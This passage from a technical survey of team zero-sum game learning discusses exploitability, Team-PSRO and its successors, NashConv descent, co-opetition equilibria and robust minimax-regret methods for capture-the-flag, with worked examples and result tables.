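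In both terms, a whole team can change its plan. If all three players toss separate fair coins in a single period of match-and-evade, no player can gain by changing alone, so a test that changed one player at a time would give zero. The exploitability is $1/4$, because the teammates could gain that much by changing together.

Finding a team's best response on a game tree is NP-hard, so in large games researchers train a new team to beat the old one and measure how much it gains. The true best response might gain more, so apart from sampling error the measured gain is a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent in match-and-evade always chooses 0, the teammates' best response is to always choose 1, which succeeds every time. A learner that starts with both teammates choosing 0 and changes one of them at a time never finds this response, so the measured gain is 0 instead of 1. A low measured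 gain can therefore come from a strong strategy or from a weak learner.

If each trained response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the true exploitability is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the measured figure, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a game as large as football.

### Team-PSRO

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, adapted a method for two-player games called policy space response oracles, or PSRO. Each team builds up a population of joint policies, where a joint policy contains one policy for each member:

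1. Start with one joint policy for each team.
2. Play every joint policy of one team against every joint policy of the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table as a small zero-sum game, which gives each team a mixture of its joint policies.
4. Train a new joint policy for each team against the other team's mixture, and add it to the population.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the new policies gain almost nothing.

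In match-and-evade, suppose the teammates start with "both 0" and the opponent with "0". The teammates learn "both 1", and the solution of the small game is then for them to use it every time. The opponent responds by learning "1". The table now has two rows and two columns, and in its solution each side chooses between its two policies with equal probability. No new policy improves on that, so the method stops.

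Before each match, the team draws a joint policy from its final mixture, using a shared random signal that the opponents cannot see. The method is therefore designed to find a TMECor. It works much like column generation, but a learning algorithm replaces the integer program.

That algorithm is MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation for several cooperating agents. During training, its critic receives all the players' private information, which makes its estimates less noisy. Each member's policy uses only what that member sees, so the team does not need the critic during play. Teammates also share the weights of one network.

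A variant called Mix-and-Match also combines members' policies from different joint policies. A team of four players with ten joint policies has $10^4$ combinations, so a full table for two such teams would have 100 million entries. In football, McAleer and colleagues therefore added only two random combinations per round.

Both versions provably reach a TMECor if every best response is exact, because a finite game has finitely many pure joint plans and each round either adds a new one or ends the search. But the number of rounds can be exponential in the size of the game, and no convergence rate is known. With trained responses, the result is an approximate TMECor only if the method stops and the responses are nearly optimal.

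The experiments measured exploitability only in small games, where an integer program could find exact best responses. In four-player Kuhn poker and liar's dice, both versions of the algorithm needed fewer best responses than fictitious team play to reach a given exploitability. Mix-and-Match needed the fewest, but took longer overall because filling in its larger table took more time than it saved by computing fewer best responses. McAleer and colleagues reported that progress in Kuhn poker levelled off even with exact best responses.

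In football, each player saw its own team, the ball and the three nearest opponents. After 1.5 billion training steps, both versions did better than *self-play*, in which each team keeps training against the other's latest policy. They had higher ratings in matches between the methods and better goal differences against the simulator's built-in players, and Mix-and-Match did best. McAleer and colleagues did not report exploitability for football, because they expected trained best responses to be too inaccurate.

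### Methods that followed

PSRO's strategy can become more exploitable from one round to the next before it improves. In each round, PSRO solves a small game to find a mixture that is safe against the policies already in the population, but a policy outside the population may do more damage to this mixture than to the previous one. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version whose exploitability never rises between rounds. That guarantee covers games between two individual players.

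Another problem is that PSRO keeps training new policies from scratch. *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this work by training one main policy throughout. That policy plays against itself and against a population of policies trained to beat its earlier versions. The aim is a *global Nash equilibrium*, which corresponds to a team Nash equilibrium, and the paper includes a two-team game in which self-play alone is very likely to miss it. In matrix games and small grid worlds, the new method had the lowest exploitability of those tested. In football, the evidence is instead a win rate of over 94 per cent against leading earlier models.

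Two other successors change how teammates learn together. Sequential PSRO, from *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024), updates teammates one after another, so each can adapt to the changes already made. In theory, no update lowers the team's reward. The method aims for a restricted form of TMECor in which teammates correlate their policies in sequence. A setting controls how much extra training time it uses to get a better payoff.

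H-PSRO, from *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024), is designed to find a TMECor for teams whose members have different abilities. A network shared by all teammates suits such teams less well, because it implicitly treats them as alike.

### Why a high win rate is weak evidence

Published results for H-PSRO and Team-PSRO show how much a win rate depends on the opponent. These are the percentages of matches they won against teams trained by three cooperative learning methods, according to the project page for *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*:

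| Opponent's training method | Team-PSRO | H-PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 95 | 100 |
| HAPPO, a method for teammates with different policies | 10 | 85 |
| MAT, which uses a transformer network | 20 | 59 |

Team-PSRO won almost all its matches against MAPPO but only one in ten against HAPPO. H-PSRO did better against all three opponents, but none of them was trained specifically to beat it, so its exploitability could still be high.

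A team can also have a high win rate because its opponents share a weakness. In match-and-evade, teammates who always choose 0 will beat any opponent who always chooses 1 but lose to any opponent who always chooses 0. Teammates who follow a shared coin flip hidden from the opponent win half the time against either. A tournament full of opponents who always choose 1 would therefore rank the most exploitable strategy above the equilibrium strategy.

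In a zero-sum game that treats both sides alike, a team playing an equilibrium strategy scores at least half on average against every opponent, counting a draw as half a win. A team that reliably scores less than half against some opponent therefore cannot be playing an equilibrium strategy. Winning matches is never equally strong evidence that a team is playing one, because an opponent that nobody has trained might still beat it.

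### Reducing the equilibrium error directly

Another approach minimises exploitability, a measure of distance from equilibrium. For two individual players in a zero-sum game, exploitability is a convex function of their mixed strategies, so descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. *Α Descent-based Method on the Duality Gap for Solving Zero-sum Games* proves that a descent method shrinks exploitability by a constant factor per step until it reaches an approximate equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to two teams whose members randomise jointly, but the method then has to handle every joint action.

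Zekeng Zeng and co-authors proposed *NashConv descent* in 2024 to find approximate Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games. *NashConv* is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. When teammates randomise independently, this sum is no longer convex, so simple descent can stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

The heads-and-tails game gives an example. Let the payoff for beating a divided team be $\omega = 0.8$. Suppose Team B's members always choose heads, and Team A's members each choose heads with probability 0.9. Each member of Team A could gain 0.164 by always choosing heads, while Team B's members cannot gain alone, so NashConv is 0.328. Every small change in the four probabilities raises it. If Team A's members choose heads more often, they have less to gain, but Team B's members can now gain by switching to tails, and these new gains are larger than the fall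 in Team A's. If Team A's members choose heads less often, they have more to gain. If Team B's members choose heads less often, their own possible gains rise by more than Team A's fall.

This point is far from the game's only Nash equilibrium, which has four fair coins. Even at that equilibrium, NashConv would be zero but exploitability would be 0.8, because each team could gain 0.4 if its members changed strategies together.

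*Constrained Exploitability Descent* (Lu, Zhu and Zhao, 2025) uses descent to learn a strategy for one side from recorded play, without new matches. In matrix games, a game tree and a small soccer game, the method found an equilibrium strategy for that side when the recordings covered all the relevant situations evenly. It also reached a much lower NashConv than an earlier method that avoids poorly recorded actions. In a robot combat game between two teams, a neural-network version did better than both imitation of the recorded players and self-play on recorded data, but this comparison does not show how close the robots were to equilibrium.

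### Teammates whose payoffs differ

All the methods above train a team on one shared reward. If members have different interests, a plan that is good for the team may collapse because someone prefers not to follow it. Zhang proposes the *co-opetition equilibrium* for a group of allies who face one opponent and can use a private mediator. The mediator draws a joint action and tells each ally only its own part. Two conditions must hold:

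- The opponent's strategy is a best response to the allies' joint distribution.
- No ally can gain by disobeying its recommendation, given the opponent's strategy.

The earlier example of two allies who each yield or dare illustrates the second condition. Half the time, the best mediator tells both allies to yield. The rest of the time, it tells one to dare and the other to yield, with each ally equally likely to be the one told to dare. An ally told to yield knows that the other will yield with probability $2/3$. Yielding then gives an expected payoff of $\tfrac23\cdot 6 + \tfrac13\cdot 2 = 14/3$, and daring gives $\tfrac23\cdot 7 = 14/3$, so the ally has no reason to disobey. An ally told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring gives 7 and yielding gives only 6. If the allies instead randomised independently in the mixed Nash equilibrium, their expected total payoff would fall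 from 10.5 to about 9.33.

Every Nash equilibrium gives a co-opetition equilibrium, so one always exists in a finite game. This also means that some co-opetition equilibria are poor outcomes, such as the one in match-and-evade where everyone always chooses 0 and the team never scores. The co-opetition equilibrium with the highest total payoff for the allies avoids this, but Zhang proves that finding it is NP-hard, and that finding any co-opetition equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

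The proof of hardness starts with any two-player game and adds a third player who has only one action and whose payoff makes the total zero. This player is teamed with one of the original players against the other, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. When teammates have different interests, even a zero-sum game between a team and one opponent can therefore be as hard as a general two-player game.

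Linear programming still works if each ally's gain from deviating is a fixed positive multiple of the team's gain, as when allies divide a common prize in unequal shares. The best co-opetition equilibrium is then the same as the TMECor of the game with the team's total payoff.

These results are all proofs, and Zhang does not test an algorithm. To use Team-PSRO for this purpose, one would have to train joint policies that no team member would gain by disobeying, and no existing learning method does this. Zhang suggests that descent methods, including NashConv descent, might find approximate solutions.

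### Teams that do not know which game they face

A trained team may also fail because conditions differ from those in training. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies capture-the-flag games in which the defending Red team knows where the flag is but the attacking Blue team does not. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, Blue maximises its average result under fixed probabilities for the flag's possible locations. Red can exploit Blue's reliance on these probabilities if it can influence where the flag goes.

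One alternative is to maximise the worst-case payoff. Suppose one of Blue's plans captures a near flag 90 per cent of the time but never captures a far one. Another captures the near flag 30 per cent of the time and the far flag 20 per cent. No plan captures the near flag more than 90 per cent of the time or the far flag more than 20 per cent. The second plan has the best worst case, but it lowers Blue's chance of capturing the near flag by 60 percentage points to raise its chance of capturing the far one by 20.

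Blue's *regret* for each location is the difference between the best it could have done against Red's strategy, had it known the location, and what it achieves. If Blue uses the first plan three quarters of the time, it captures the near flag 75 per cent of the time and the far flag 5 per cent. Its regret is then 15 percentage points for either flag, and no other mixture has a smaller maximum regret. In a *minimax-regret equilibrium*, Blue minimises its largest regret over all locations, and Red plays a best response for each location.

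This can give too much weight to a very unlikely location. Aggarwal and How therefore propose a *probabilistically robust minimax-regret equilibrium* (PR-MRE), which allows only probability distributions in which any group of locations that was originally unlikely stays unlikely. In their main test, the original probabilities were 10 per cent for the left flag, 35 for the right and 55 for the middle. The left flag's probability could rise to at most 15 per cent, but the rest could be split in any way between the other two.

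A PR-MRE provably exists under convexity and continuity conditions, which finite games satisfy if the teams can randomise jointly. A version of PSRO with exact calculations provably finds one after finitely many rounds. The trained version does not have this guarantee. It measures regret against the best policy in Blue's current population, because training the best policy for every location would take too long.

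The main experiment had three attackers against two defenders. Red's strategy stayed fixed while Blue learned to respond, training by four methods from the same starting network. Aggarwal and How repeated this with 24 sets of random starting conditions and three Red strategies. Blue scored 1 for a capture and $-1$ for a failure. The table gives the average difference in worst-case regret between PR-MRE and each of the other methods, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Negative numbers favour PR-MRE.

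| Red's fixed strategy | Compared with Bayesian training | Compared with minimax regret | Compared with worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | −0.183 (−0.325 to −0.039) | −0.628 (−0.701 to −0.552) | 0.013 (−0.033 to 0.057) |
| Minimax regret | −0.146 (−0.288 to −0.005) | −0.039 (−0.093 to 0.013) | 0.033 (−0.012 to 0.078) |
| PR-MRE | −0.155 (−0.276 to −0.038) | −0.059 (−0.114 to −0.004) | 0.005 (−0.036 to 0.046) |

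PR-MRE clearly reduced worst-case regret compared with Bayesian training. A difference of 0.183 corresponds to about nine percentage points in the chance of a capture. The two methods had almost the same average payoff. PR-MRE's large advantage over ordinary minimax regret appeared against only one Red strategy. In one run that Aggarwal and How examined in detail, minimax-regret training had spent most of its time on the unlikely left flag.

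The method that maximised the worst-case payoff over the same set of distributions did about as well as PR-MRE. Aggarwal and How then designed a second map to separate the two methods, with an easy right flag and a difficult middle one. Against the Bayesian Red strategy on that map, each method did better on the quantity it was designed to optimise. PR-MRE's worst-case regret was 0.065 lower, and the other method's worst-case payoff was 0.044 higher.

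The experiment may understate each method's regret, because the best result for each flag came from the policies available in the experiment, and a better policy may exist. Using a better policy's result could shift the differences between methods in either direction. Since Red stayed fixed, the experiment also did not measure how much a newly trained Red team could gain against Blue's final strategy.
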